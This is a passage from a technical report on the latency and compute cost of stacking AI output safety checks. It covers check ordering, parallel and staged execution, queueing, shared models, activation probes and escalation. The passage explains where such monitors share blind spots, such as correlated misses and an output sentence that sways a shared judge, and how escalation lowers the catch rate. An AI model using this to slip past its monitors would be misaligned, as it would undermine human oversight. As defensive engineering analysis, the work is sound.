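The rule also holds for a different pattern of results. *A Comparison of Decision Analysis and Expert Rules for Sequential Diagnosis* (2013) covers a broken machine with exactly one faulty part. The search costs least when the parts are tested in order of testing cost divided by the probability that the part is faulty. Output checks would fit this pattern if they were so specialised that exactly one caught each bad output.

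For bad outputs the blocking probability is 1 − m, and for good ones it is f. The four-check example gives these ratios:

| Check | Bad outputs: t / (1 − m) | Good outputs: t / f |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 ms | 5,000 ms |
| B | 62.5 ms | 10,000 ms |
| C | 167 ms | 30,000 ms |
| D | 842 ms | 80,000 ms |

D catches the most bad outputs but belongs last because it is so slow. A fast check does not always belong first, either. A 1 ms check that caught only 1% of bad outputs would have a ratio of 100 ms, so it would belong after B despite being 50 times faster than B.

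The order is A, B, C, D in both columns, so it is the fastest for any mix of good and bad outputs. Reversing it raises the average time from 53 ms to 808 ms for bad outputs, but only from 995 ms to 1,003 ms for good ones. If 1% of outputs are bad, the average over all traffic is 986 ms for the best order and 1,001 ms for the reverse, a difference of 1.5%. If 0.01% are bad, the difference is 0.7%.

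In other stacks, the two columns can give different orders. When bad outputs are rare, the average latency over all traffic depends mostly on good outputs, so minimising it favours running checks that raise many false alarms per millisecond first. This saves time only by wrongly blocking good outputs sooner, so the ratios for bad outputs are usually the better guide.

The rule can fail when checks miss the same outputs. Suppose X and Y each take 100 ms and miss the same 20% of bad outputs, while Z takes 120 ms and independently misses 30%. The ratio of time to catch rate is 125 ms for X and Y and 171 ms for Z, so the rule puts Z last, for an average of 144 ms per bad output. Y catches nothing that X missed, so running the checks in the order X, Z, Y reduces the average to 130 ms.

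*Cost-Optimal Decision Diagrams for Stochastic Boolean Function Evaluation* proves that finding the fastest way to test an arbitrary logical formula is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula, for which no efficient method is known. A small stack of checks is much easier because testing continues only after a pass, so the operator only has to choose an order, and four checks have 24 possible orders. If every check has been run on the same labelled outputs, a short program can use the verdicts to compute the average time for each order without assuming the checks are independent.

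### Measured running times

Measurements of added latency from 2026 range from almost nothing to more than 20 seconds. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) timed a language model that Uber uses to check both the requests sent to its AI agents and the agents' replies. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared many guard models under the same conditions. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested safeguards for simulated household robots.

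| Check | Time | Hardware and conditions | Not included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's guard model (Pal and colleagues) | median 19–25 ms, 99th percentile 77–104 ms | one accelerator, model not named; 5–50 requests a second | application and network time |
| Small prompt classifier (Ahmed and colleagues) | median 41 ms, 99th percentile 326 ms | one Tesla T4 GPU, one prompt at a time | ten warm-up calls |
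| Guard models that answer directly (Liu and colleagues) | mostly 29–74 ms | GPU not named; batches of eight | percentiles |
| Guard models that write out their reasoning first (Liu and colleagues) | 425–792 ms | same | same |
| Four-stage pipeline (Dewangan and Msahli) | 95th percentile 118 ms | one NVIDIA GPU with 24 GB of memory | 4–5 s for large models run centrally |
| Pure rules for robots (Wang and colleagues) | mean 0.00 s per task | hardware not stated | planning and simulation |
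| Fine-tuned guard models for robots (Wang and colleagues) | mean 0.12–0.60 s per task | same | same |
| Robot safeguards that rely on general language models (Wang and colleagues) | mean 7.59–22.81 s per task | same | same |

Much of the difference in latency between guard models comes from how much text they write before giving a verdict. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 8B wrote about 3 tokens (words or pieces of words) and took 29 ms. GuardReasoner-8B wrote about 285 tokens, most of them reasoning, and took 792 ms. ThinkGuard-8B gives its verdict after 38 ms and then takes another 1.45 seconds to write an explanation, but a stack can act on the verdict without waiting.

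These times are per input, measured in batches of eight. If each one is the batch time divided by eight, each output took about eight times as long as listed, because it waited for the whole batch.

Uber's check is fast partly because the model writes a single token, "allow" or "block", and partly because about 93% of its input is a fixed set of instructions that the system processes once and reuses. Before the model runs, the system rejects inputs above 4,096 tokens, which make up 2.1% of production traffic. An operator who copies this limit has to choose between blocking overlong outputs, which adds false alarms, and passing them unchecked, which adds misses.

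In an earlier comparison of candidates, Pal and colleagues measured a median of 95 ms for the same model, about four times the later figure, so a running time measured on one system may not hold on another. They also tried models from OpenAI and Anthropic through the companies' online interfaces, but network and serving delays kept these from consistently meeting the target of under 100 ms.

The slow calls matter as much as the typical ones. The 99th percentile latency was about four times the median for Uber's model and eight times for the small classifier, though the second ratio is uncertain because it comes from only 100 prompts. The ratio for an exponential distribution is 6.6, which lies between the two, so the earlier example with five checks is a reasonable rough model. Load affects the slow calls most. As traffic to Uber's model rose from 5 to 50 requests a second, the median grew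 by about 6 ms and the 99th percentile by about 27 ms.

The robot safeguards that take several seconds make repeated calls to general language models. One has several models debate each instruction, which takes 9.72 s on average. The slowest takes 22.81 s, but that time covers many checks over a whole task, because it reasons about every action before the robot performs it. Fast checks add little to the wait when they run in series with a check as slow as the debate. For example, adding a 50 ms guard model would lengthen the wait by about 0.5%.

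## Added latency when checks run at the same time

When all the checks start at the same moment, an output that passes them waits only for the slowest one:

added latency = max(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ)

In the four-check example, the added latency is D's 800 ms. Traefik's *Parallel LLM Guard*, the documentation for a component that runs several guards on each request to a language model, describes the same change, from the sum of the guards' response times to the longest one. The formula assumes the operator holds the output until every check has passed it. Holding the output is the default in OpenAI's guide *streaming output*, which also uses "in parallel" for checks that run while the user is already reading the text.

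A bad output is blocked at the first alarm, and the system can then cancel the other checks. In the example, half of the bad outputs stop after 5 ms, 40% after 50 ms and 9% after 150 ms, while the remaining 1% take 800 ms. The average is 44 ms, compared with 53 ms in series. Running the checks in parallel therefore mostly benefits outputs that the stack releases.

### The slowest of several varying times

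When running times vary, the slowest of several is usually slower than a typical one. Let F(t) be the chance that a single check finishes within t milliseconds. (The t distinguishes it from the false alarm rate F.) All n checks finish within t only if each of them does. If their times are independent and have the same distribution,

chance that all n checks finish within t = F(t)ⁿ

If the distributions differ, we multiply the checks' individual chances instead.

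For exponential times with a mean of 100 ms, F(t) is 1 − e^(−t/100). *The Random Walk of High Frequency Trading* (2014) derives the mean of the slowest time from F(t)ⁿ by integration. The result is the mean of one check multiplied by

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

*Probable Approximate Coordination* (2023) reaches this result with a shorter argument. Exponential times are memoryless, so a check that has already run for 200 ms has the same distribution of remaining time as one that has just started. With five checks running, each averaging 100 ms, the first finishes after 100/5 = 20 ms on average. The other four can then be treated as new, so the next finishes after another 100/4 = 25 ms on average. The remaining gaps average 33, 50 and 100 ms, and all five add up to 228 ms.

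| Checks | Mean in series | Mean in parallel | 99th percentile in series | 99th percentile in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 ms | 100 ms | 461 ms | 461 ms |
| 2 | 200 ms | 150 ms | 664 ms | 530 ms |
| 5 | 500 ms | 228 ms | 1,160 ms | 621 ms |
| 10 | 1,000 ms | 293 ms | 1,878 ms | 690 ms |

The sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n grows slowly, so doubling the mean wait for ten checks would take about 196 checks. For large n, the sum is close to ln n + 0.577, a standard result that *Rateless Codes for Near-Perfect Load Balancing in Distributed Matrix-Vector Multiplication* (2018) uses to analyse delays in distributed computing. Much of the wait comes from the last check to finish. With five checks, four have finished after 128 ms on average, and the fifth takes another 100 ms.

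These figures depend on the shape of the distribution. *A Stochastic Performance Model for Pipelined Krylov Methods* (2016) compares exponential times with uniform ones, which are equally likely to fall anywhere in a range. If each check takes a uniform time between 0 and 200 ms, the mean is again 100 ms, but the slowest of n checks averages 200 × n/(n + 1) ms. That is 167 ms for five checks and 182 ms for ten, and it is always below 200 ms. With exponential times of the same mean, the average for the slowest check exceeds 200 ms once there are four checks.

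A few very slow calls have the opposite effect. In the earlier example, each of five checks takes 50 ms, except for 0.9% of calls, which take one second. Running the checks in parallel lowers the mean wait from 293 ms to 92 ms, but the 99th percentile falls only from 1,200 ms to 1,000 ms, because starting the checks together doesn't shorten a slow call.

### The slow tail

For five independent checks to all finish within a limit 99% of the time, each must do so 99.8% of the time (0.99^(1/5)). With ten checks, each must do so 99.9% of the time. If each of five checks finishes within 461 ms 99% of the time, all five do so only 95% of the time.

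An operator can plan with the largest of the five checks' 99.8th percentiles. The stack's 99th percentile cannot exceed this value, however the checks' times are related, by the same argument as in series. For the exponential checks, this bound is 621 ms, which matches the true value to the nearest millisecond. The series bound was 3,107 ms, against a true value of 1,160 ms.

Engineers at Google calculated the size of this effect in services that send each request to many servers at once. Suppose a server usually answers in 10 ms but takes more than a second for 1% of requests. If a request needs answers from 100 such servers, 63% of requests take more than a second. With 2,000 servers, almost one in five requests takes more than a second, even if each server is that slow for only one request in 10,000.

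"The Tail at Scale" reports latencies from a Google service that uses a very large number of servers. The 99th-percentile latency was 10 ms for a single server's answer, 70 ms for the first 95% of answers, and 140 ms for all of them, so half of the 140 ms came from waiting for the slowest 5%. A stack of output checks is much smaller. If five checks are each independently slow 1% of the time, 4.9% of outputs have at least one slow check, which matters for a 99th-percentile target but hardly changes the typical wait.

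One way Google reduced delays was to send a second copy of a slow request to another machine and use whichever answer came first. If the second copy goes out only after the first has taken longer than 95% of requests do, the extra load is about 5%. In a test that read 1,000 values from 100 servers, sending a second copy after 10 ms cut the 99.9th percentile latency from 1,800 ms to 74 ms and added 2% more requests. For the five exponential checks, a second call after 300 ms would lower the stack's 99th percentile latency from 621 ms to about 460 ms. This works only if the delay comes from the machine, because a very long output is slow to check on any machine.

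### Times that rise together

The figures so far assume that the checks' times are independent, but a long output slows every check that has to read all of it, so the slowest check differs less from the others. If all five exponential checks always took the same time as each other, running them in parallel would take as long as running one, with a mean of 100 ms and a 99th percentile of 461 ms. In series, the same dependence raises the 99th percentile from 1,160 ms to 2,303 ms. Running checks in parallel therefore helps most when their times rise and fall together.

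Real checks are likely to fall between these extremes. Suppose each check's time is the sum of two exponential parts with means of 50 ms. One part depends on the output's length and is the same for all five checks, and the other is independent. The mean wait in parallel is then

50 + 50 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) = 164 ms

If both parts were independent between checks, it would be 190 ms. In series, the mean is 500 ms either way.

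*vLLM Semantic Router* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports how text length affects latency. The system runs classifiers on each request to decide which model should answer it and which safety rules apply. On one GPU, a classifier took 6 ms for 512 tokens and 237 ms for 8,192 tokens. Texts of equal length took nearly equal times. When three classifiers handled one request at a time, the 95th percentile latency was within 5% of the median at every length tested. For small classifiers like these, length and load probably cause most of the variation in latency, and both tend to affect all the checks at once. Judges that write out their reasoning may vary more independently, because two judges can write very different amounts about the same output.

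The same study shows that a parallel latency figure can mix percentiles. Seven of its classifiers had median times between 15 and 60 ms, which add up to 340 ms. The paper gives a time of about 120 ms for running them in parallel, but this is the slowest classifier's 99th percentile rather than its median. The other six had 99th percentiles between 45 and 115 ms. If the classifiers don't slow one another down, all seven finish within 120 ms in 93% to 99% of runs, depending on how correlated their times are.

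### When one check is much slower than the rest

Running checks in parallel cannot reduce the wait below the time of the slowest check. For n checks that take equal time, it divides the wait by n. In the four-check example, it saves 205 of 1,005 ms, or about 20%, because D takes 800 ms. If the check times are instead independent and exponentially distributed, with the example's times as their means, the mean wait is 825 ms in parallel and 1,005 ms in series. The 99th percentile falls by 6%, from 3,907 ms in series to 3,684 ms in parallel.

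Running A, B and C one after another while D runs beside them would achieve the same saving, because they would finish after 205 ms, long before D. Making any of those three faster would not shorten the wait for released outputs. Halving D's time would save 400 ms whether the checks run in series or in parallel. Once D takes less than 150 ms, C becomes the slowest check, and speeding up D further has no effect in parallel.

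Some systems group checks into stages that run in series, with the checks inside each stage running in parallel. The total wait is then the sum of the times taken by the slowest check in each stage. If A, B and C run together and D starts once all three have passed the output, the example stack takes 150 + 800 = 950 ms.

Kim, Kwack and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment*, use this structure to check images against written rules such as a building code. Their system breaks a rule into simple statements, for example that an obstruction is inside a corridor. For all the statements at once, it first selects which objects to look for. It then searches for all of those objects at once. If a search fails, a further stage tries other words for the object, which they assume happens in a fifth of cases. For food safety, the slowest call in each stage averaged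 7.9, 2.7 and 4.6 seconds, so the formula gives

7.9 + 2.7 + 0.2 × 4.6 = 11.5 s

which agrees with their reported 11.6 s apart from rounding. The totals for the other three kinds of rule were between 8.6 and 10.7 s.

Each statement added to a rule adds a parallel call. When call times vary, the slowest of 20 calls tends to be slower than the slowest of five, although the increase may be small. Kim, Kwack and colleagues argue that a more complex rule does not make the check slower, because the extra calls run in parallel. That would be true if every call took the same time.

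### What a latency budget restricts

Suppose an operator wants the lowest escape probability P while adding at most T milliseconds of latency. In series, the checks' running times must sum to at most T. If the checks miss independently, minimizing P means maximizing the sum of ln(1/m), where m is each check's miss probability. Choosing the checks is then a knapsack problem, in which each check has value ln(1/m) and weight equal to its running time, and the total weight can't exceed T. In parallel, the operator can run any number of checks, as long as each takes at most T milliseconds.

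| Latency budget | Best choice in series | P | Best choice in parallel | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | B | 0.2 | A, B | 0.1 |
| 150 ms | A and B, or C alone | 0.1 | A, B, C | 0.01 |
| 200 ms | B, C | 0.02 | A, B, C | 0.01 |
| 800 ms | A, B, C | 0.01 | A, B, C, D | 0.0005 |
| 1,000 ms | B, C, D | 0.001 | A, B, C, D | 0.0005 |

With a 200 ms budget, A, B and C don't all fit in series because together they take 205 ms, so A is left out. In parallel, all three fit, as would any other check that takes 200 ms or less. The largest difference in the table is at 800 ms, where D fits in parallel but would use the whole budget in series. D alone has P = 0.05, so the best series stack leaves it out.

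Choosing checks by value per millisecond can miss the best series stack. A contributes 0.14 per millisecond, B 0.032 and C 0.015. With a 200 ms limit, an operator who adds checks in that order takes A and B and has too little time left for C, which gives P = 0.1, five times the best possible value. For a small stack, the operator can try every combination, since ten checks have only 1,024.

A limit on false alarms can cancel the advantage of running checks in parallel. A, B and C together have a false alarm rate of 1.10%, so an operator who accepts at most 1% can't use all three, even though they fit within 200 ms. The best remaining choice is B and C, the same stack as in series, with a false alarm rate of just under 1% and P = 0.02.

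When running times vary, a parallel budget does limit the number of checks. If the stack must finish within T in 99% of cases, the number of independent checks with the same time distribution is at most

n ≤ ln 0.99 / ln F(T), rounded down

With exponential times that average 100 ms, a budget of 500 ms allows only one check in either arrangement. A budget of 700 ms allows two checks in series or eleven in parallel, and 1,000 ms allows three in series or 221 in parallel. The parallel limit grows so quickly that false alarms will usually restrict the number of checks before latency does. Eleven checks with a false alarm rate of 0.5% each would block 5.4% of good outputs.

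An operator also has to decide whether the latency budget applies to each check or to the whole stack. At Uber, Pal and colleagues set the budget as a fixed fraction of the application's response time, which gave a target of under 100 ms for 90% of calls to each guard model. If five independent checks each only just met that target, all five would finish within 100 ms 59% of the time. For the whole stack to meet the target, each check would have to finish in time on 97.9% of calls. Uber's guard model finished 99% of calls within 77 ms at the lightest load tested, so five equally fast and independent checks on separate machines could meet the target at that load.

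### When checks can run together

Running checks in parallel is safe only if no check needs another's result. NVIDIA's *Executing Input and Output Rails in Parallel*, a tutorial for software that adds checks to a model's inputs and outputs, recommends running checks in parallel when they are independent and share no state. It recommends running them in sequence during development because this makes errors easier to find. An example configuration in NVIDIA's *Parallel Execution of Input and Output Rails* runs two output checks, a content-safety model and a "self check", in parallel.

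NVIDIA warns that when input checks change the text while running in parallel, the result can depend on which one finishes first, and it advises running such checks in sequence. Output checks can have the same problem. Suppose one check removes personal names while another looks for threats against named people. The second check may read the text before or after the names are removed, so its verdict can change from run to run. Even if it always reads the original, its verdict applies to text the user never sees. The operator can avoid both problems by running the rewriting check first, then running the others in parallel on its output. If A were the rewriting check, the example stack would take 5 + 800 = 805 ms.

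The checks also need enough computing power to run at the same time. NVIDIA recommends running checks in parallel when they spend most of their time waiting for another service, such as a model called through an API. When checks are limited by the local processor, running them in parallel may not help and can add overhead.

In the four-check example, suppose the checks share one processor that any of them could fully occupy, and the processor divides its time equally among the unfinished checks. A then finishes after 20 ms instead of 5, B after 155 ms, C after 355 ms and D after 1,005 ms. Released outputs wait as long as in series because the processor has the same amount of work to do. Bad outputs wait an average of 114 ms instead of 53 ms because the slow checks delay the fast ones, which catch most bad outputs.

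In measurements from the *vLLM Semantic Router* project, running three classifiers in parallel saved little or no time compared with running them in series. At 512 tokens, one classifier took 6 ms on a GPU, and three in parallel on the same type of GPU took 19 ms. At 4,096 tokens, the times were 58 ms and 167 ms. Across the four text lengths with both figures, three classifiers took 2.9 to 3.6 times as long as one. The comparison is not exact, because the figures for three classifiers cover the whole classification process and those for one cover only the model. But Liu, Chen and colleagues also conclude from tests with many simultaneous requests that the GPU handles them one after another. With 20 requests at once, the median time for a 512-token text rose from 19 ms to 142 ms.

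Memory can also be a limit. A single classifier could process a text of 8,192 tokens on that GPU, but three running together ran out of memory on texts longer than about 4,000 tokens. Replacing the part of the computation whose memory use grows with the square of the text's length solved this. Three classifiers could then process 8,192 tokens in 105 ms, less than half the time one had needed before. On a shared processor, making each check more efficient can therefore reduce the wait far more than starting the checks together.

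## What the checks cost in machines

Four checks that start at the same moment need four processors instead of one. This suggests that running checks in parallel multiplies the fleet, the set of machines that an operator must keep running. But although each output occupies more machines at once, it occupies them for less time, and the average number of busy machines depends only on the total:

busy machines = outputs per second × machine time per output

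This is a case of Little's law, a theorem of queueing theory. In any system whose backlog does not keep growing, the average number of items inside equals the average arrival rate times the average time an item spends there. The law requires no assumption about when outputs arrive or how running times vary.

Suppose 100 outputs a second go through the four-check example, and each machine handles one output at a time. If every check runs to the end, each output needs 1,005 ms of machine time. The outputs arriving each second therefore need 100.5 seconds of machine time, which keeps 100.5 machines busy on average. This total is the same whether the checks run in series or in parallel. In series, an output occupies one machine for 1,005 ms. In parallel, it occupies four machines for the first 5 ms and only D's machine after 150 ms.

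The number of machines needed grows with the number of checks. Five equal checks need five times the machine time of one, whether they run in series or in parallel. The two arrangements differ in how much work they avoid after a check raises an alarm.

### Stopping early and cancelling

In series, an alarm prevents the later checks from starting, so a bad output in the example takes 53 ms of machine time on average. In parallel, all four checks have already started. If A raises an alarm after 5 ms, each of the four machines has worked for 5 ms, which makes 20 ms in all. An alarm from B comes after 155 ms of work and one from C after 355 ms. If the system then cancels the remaining checks, the average for a bad output is

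0.5 × 20 + 0.4 × 155 + 0.09 × 355 + 0.01 × 1,005 = 114 ms

For good outputs, the averages are 995 ms in series and 997 ms in parallel with cancelling. The table gives the number of busy machines at 100 outputs a second. It includes the staged arrangement, in which D starts only after A, B and C have all passed the output.

| Arrangement | Wait for released outputs | Busy machines, bad outputs very rare | Half of outputs bad | All outputs bad |
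|---|---|---|---|---|
| In series | 1,005 ms | 99.5 | 52.4 | 5.3 |
| A, B, C together, then D, with cancelling | 950 ms | 99.6 | 53.7 | 7.8 |
| All in parallel, with cancelling | 800 ms | 99.7 | 55.5 | 11.4 |
| A, B, C together, then D, without cancelling | 950 ms | 99.6 | 60.5 | 21.3 |
| All in parallel, without cancelling | 800 ms | 100.5 | 100.5 | 100.5 |

In ordinary traffic, running all four checks in parallel saves 205 ms per released output and needs one extra machine per hundred, or a fifth of a machine with cancelling. The increase in machines is small because released outputs need the same work in series and in parallel. Only blocked outputs can add work, so the increase cannot exceed the share of outputs blocked times the full machine time. With 2.1% of outputs blocked, that limit is 2.1 machines per hundred.

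The difference becomes large only when the stack blocks much of the traffic, for example during an attack. Even then, the parallel fleet needs at most 100.5 busy machines at this arrival rate, so an operator with enough machines for ordinary traffic has enough for any mix of good and bad outputs.

Cancelling saves work only when the checks finish at different times. Four checks that each take exactly 100 ms finish together, so nothing is left to cancel. In parallel, they use 400 ms of machine time on every output. In series, with m = 0.1 and f = 0.5%, they use an average of 397 ms on a good output and 111 ms on a bad one.

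Traefik's component for parallel guards cancels the guards still running as soon as one blocks the text. This saves machine time only if the service behind the cancelled call stops computing when the connection closes, which an operator should test. The component also stops if any guard fails, and returns an error instead of the output. If four guards each failed on 0.1% of calls, about 0.4% of outputs would go undelivered because of these errors alone.

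Where cancelling is impossible, running checks in stages still achieves most of the reduction in machines. With half of the outputs bad and no cancelling, the staged arrangement needs 60.5 busy machines instead of 100.5, because D never starts on outputs that A, B or C has blocked. However, released outputs wait 950 ms, which loses most of the time saved. Running A alone first and then the other three together takes only 805 ms and needs 75.5 machines. A is fast enough to be worth waiting for, even though it catches only half of the bad outputs.

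The machines may differ greatly in price, which the count does not reflect. D accounts for about 80 of the 100 busy machines and, as a language model, would probably need expensive processors, while A's pattern rules could run on half of an ordinary machine. Making D twice as fast would save about 40 machines, far more than any change of timing could save in ordinary traffic.

### Spare capacity

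An operator needs more machines than the average number of busy ones, because outputs arrive irregularly and queues form. A machine's utilisation, ρ, is the share of time it is busy. For a single machine with random arrivals and exponential running times, Little's law gives the average response time R, which includes both waiting and running. An arriving output finds λR others ahead of it on average, where λ is the arrival rate. Each of them needs a further t on average, because exponential times are memoryless. So

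R = t + λR × t = t + ρR, which gives R = t / (1 − ρ)

A check that runs for 100 ms on average takes 200 ms at 50% utilisation, 500 ms at 80% and 1,000 ms at 90%.

Suppose an operator wants five such checks in parallel to be as fast, on average, as one check at 80% utilisation. In this kind of queue, the response time also follows an exponential distribution. If the five queues were independent, the slowest response would therefore average 2.28 times R, the same factor as for running times. To keep it at 500 ms, the operator needs

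2.28 × 100 / (1 − ρ) = 500, so ρ = 54%

Running each check at 54% utilisation instead of 80% takes 47% more machines for the same work (0.80 / 0.543 = 1.47).

This overstates the need, because the queues are not independent. Every output joins all five at the same moment, so a burst of traffic lengthens all of them together. Queueing theorists call this a fork-join queue, in which a job splits into parts on arrival, each part joins its own queue, and the job is finished when the last part is. *Coding for Fast Content Download* (2012) explains that response times in such a system are "associated", a form of positive dependence that makes their expected maximum smaller than if they were independent.

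*RAID Organizations for Improved Reliability and Performance* (2024), a tutorial on storage systems, gives an exact result for two queues. The slower response averages (12 − ρ)/8 times R, where ρ is utilisation. At very low utilisation, queues rarely form and the factor is close to the 1.5 that independence predicts. At 80% utilisation it is 1.4.

No exact formula is known for three or more queues, as Wang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Approximations and Bounds for (n, k) Fork-Join Queues*, explain. They use an approximation that Nelson and Tantawi published in 1988, which extends the two-queue result. With Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, it is

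mean for n queues ≈ [Hₙ/H₂ + (4/11) × (1 − Hₙ/H₂) × ρ] × (12 − ρ)/8 × R

For five checks and a target of 500 ms, it gives a utilisation of about 60%, which takes 34% more machines instead of 47%.

Bounds show how far off the approximation could be. *Capacity Planning for Vertical Search Engines* (2010) uses two simple bounds for a search engine that sends each query to every index server. The average response time lies between R and Hₙ times R, or between 500 and 1,142 ms for five checks at 80% utilisation. *Latency-Redundancy Tradeoff in Distributed Read-Write Systems* (2021) describes a tighter lower bound, based on independent queues with evenly spaced arrivals. For the same five checks, this bound is 615 ms, and the approximation gives 959 ms. All these models assume that the running times are independent. If long outputs slow every check, the true average should be lower than the approximation.

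With the extra 34% of machines, five parallel checks are as fast as one. Five checks in series can't reach that speed with any number of machines, because they take 500 ms on average even without queueing. The table makes a fairer comparison by setting the same latency target for both arrangements. It assumes five 100 ms checks at 100 outputs a second, which keep 50 machines busy in either arrangement.

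| Target for the mean response | Utilisation in series | Machines in series | Utilisation in parallel | Machines in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 ms | not possible | not possible | 60% | about 84 |
| 1,000 ms | 50% | 100 | 81% | about 62 |
| 2,500 ms | 80% | about 63 | 93% | about 54 |

The parallel arrangement needs fewer machines for the same response time. An output waits in all five queues at once instead of one after another, so each queue can be longer and the machines can run closer to capacity.

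Large fleets need less spare capacity than these figures suggest, because machines running the same check can share a queue. At 80% utilisation, ten machines sharing a queue have an average response time of about 120 ms, compared with 500 ms if each has its own queue. Most of the 120 ms is the time the check takes to run, which extra machines don't reduce.

The number of machines needed depends on which latency percentile has to meet the target. In load tests from Uber by Pal and colleagues, 90th percentile latency stayed between 57 and 61 ms at every load, under the 100 ms target. The 99th percentile crossed 100 ms at 30 requests a second, although the accelerator was busy less than 65% of the time even at the highest load. Serving 300 requests a second would take at most six accelerators if the target applied to the 90th percentile, and about ten if it applied to the 99th.

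The example ignores that accelerators can process several outputs together. When they do, Little's law gives the number of outputs in progress, not the number of busy machines. At 50 requests a second and a median latency of 25 ms, Uber's accelerator probably had one or two requests in progress at a time. To estimate how many machines are needed, an operator can divide the number of outputs in progress by the number one machine can handle together without missing the latency target.

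### Low traffic

When traffic is low, the number of machines depends on how many separate models must stay loaded. Suppose one output arrives every ten seconds. The four-check example then keeps an average of 0.1 machines busy. If each check has its own machine, D's is busy 8% of the time and A's 0.05%. The operator pays for four machines whether the checks run in series or in parallel.

If all four checks fit on one machine, it can run them in series and will be busy 10% of the time. Adding a second machine for D, while A, B and C share the first, is enough to cut the wait to 800 ms.

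Running equal checks in parallel multiplies the number of machines needed when traffic is low, but the difference disappears as traffic grows. Five 100 ms checks that fit on one machine need only that machine in series, but need five machines to run fully in parallel. At 80% utilisation, one machine can run all five checks on 1.6 outputs a second, so at eight outputs a second the operator needs five machines in either arrangement.

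An operator using a hosted service that charges per call doesn't pay for idle machines, because the provider can use them for other customers' requests. The operator pays only for the work done, but the network adds some delay to each call.

### Sharing one model between checks

Checks that use the same model can share one copy of it. Liu, Chen and colleagues run several classifiers from a single base model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the base model's weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, for each task. If a base model takes 16 GB of memory and each adapter takes 0.1 GB, five checks need 16.5 GB instead of the 80 GB needed for five full copies.

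Sharing one base model among the checks, with an adapter for each, mainly helps at low traffic, where memory determines how many machines the checks need. It may not reduce computation, because each adapter changes the base model's calculations and the text may have to go through the model once per task. This is consistent with the same project's earlier measurements, in which three classifiers on one GPU took about three times as long as one.

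The router also skips any classifier that no active rule refers to. An operator can do the same with output checks. For example, if a system has no access to customer records, leaving out a check that looks only for leaked customer records saves all the machine time that check would use, without letting more bad outputs through.

At Uber, Pal and colleagues instead share one 30-billion-parameter model across input checks, output checks and many different agents. The model's prompt includes the lists of what each agent may and may not do, so a new agent needs a new list but no new model. Traffic from all the agents keeps the same machines busy.

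Asking several questions in one call can save more. Suppose an output has 500 tokens and each of five questions takes 200 tokens of instructions. Five separate calls require processing 5 × 700 = 3,500 tokens, while one combined call requires 500 + 5 × 200 = 1,500. The operator can save nearly as much with separate calls by putting the output before the question in each one, because the server can then process the output once and reuse the stored result.

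Checks that share a model may miss more of the same outputs. If the base model can't process a language or misinterprets slang, every adapter starts from the same error. In a single call, the answers can also influence one another, and a sentence in the output that leads the model to classify everything as harmless could change all five verdicts. Yang's judges were separate models and still shared many misses, so checks built on one model could plausibly overlap at least as much.

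A check can instead reuse activations, the thousands of internal values that the language model computed for each token while writing the output. A linear probe multiplies these values by learned weights and adds up the results to get a score. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would take about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier based on the much smaller Gemma 3 4B would take about 8 billion, or roughly 20,000 times as many.

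The researchers ranked attempted attacks by the scores of their probe on Claude Sonnet 4 and of two separate classifiers. The probe's ranking agreed less with the larger classifier's than the two classifiers' rankings agreed with each other, although all three had similar training data. Averaging the scores of the probe and the larger classifier stopped more attacks than averaging those of the two classifiers. The researchers chose the weights for these averages on the same test data, which makes both combinations look better than they are, but the probe and the larger classifier did almost as well with equal weights.

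The result suggests that sharing computation with the generator may be safer than sharing it between checks, but it doesn't give an escape probability, because agreement between rankings isn't the same as a joint miss rate. Sharing computation with the generator also requires the operator to read the generator's activations, which is usually impossible for a model behind another company's interface.

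### The cost compared with generation

The sizes of the check and the generator give a rough estimate of how much computation the check adds. Processing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, the approximation that Cunningham and colleagues use for Gemma. If the generator has 70 billion parameters, a check with 8 billion that reads each token once adds about 11% to the computation for those tokens. Five such checks add about 57%, whether they run in series or in parallel.

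A fuller estimate counts all the tokens that each check reads and writes. *Constitutional Classifiers* did this with 1,000 random pairs of prompts and answers from Claude's production traffic. Anthropic's trained classifiers write one token or none, so the compute they use can be calculated from the length of the text. Classifiers that reason before answering write a varying amount, so the researchers had to run them on the sample to measure it.

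That first generation of classifiers added about 23% to the compute needed to run the model. Cunningham and colleagues report how much compute three later systems added, relative to that amount. The last column of the table shows their figures multiplied by 23%. The results are approximate because the systems protected different models, and the same check adds a smaller percentage to the compute of a larger model.

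| System | Computation relative to the first generation | Approximate addition to the cost of generation |
|---|---|---|
| First generation: separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 23% |
| One classifier that reads the answer with its prompt | 150% | 35% |
| Small classifier first, larger one for flagged text | 27.8% | 6% |
| Probe first, larger classifier for flagged text | 3.5% | 0.8% |

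The last figure is close to Anthropic's estimate of roughly 1% for traffic on Claude Opus 4, reported in *Exstill* (2026), a proposal for a specialised AI chip. Much of the saving comes from escalation, because most traffic never reaches the larger classifier. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) likewise cites a system that came close to a language model's accuracy with little more compute than a probe uses. But a newer classifier model and more efficient serving had already cut the larger classifier's compute to a third before any escalation.

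Broader monitoring can take much more computation. In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that monitoring its AI systems with access to tools took roughly 20% as much computation as the activity being monitored, though this varied widely between kinds of work. The monitoring covered training and evaluation runs with tools for models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above, and all use of the more capable Astra with tools. Unlike a stack that holds each output back, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The 20% doesn't include staff time, which grows with the number of false alarms.

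## Ways to cut delay that let more bad outputs through

Escalation produced much of the compute savings in Anthropic's newer classifiers. It also saves time because most outputs skip the slow check, but the slow check can't flag the outputs that skip it. Setting time limits and displaying text early have a similar drawback. All three weaken the any-alarm rule, so the product formula no longer gives the escape probability.

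### Escalation

Suppose D sees only the outputs that B flags, and the system blocks an output only if D objects as well. The system then stops a bad output only when both checks catch it. If they miss independently,

P = 1 − (1 − m₁) × (1 − m₂)
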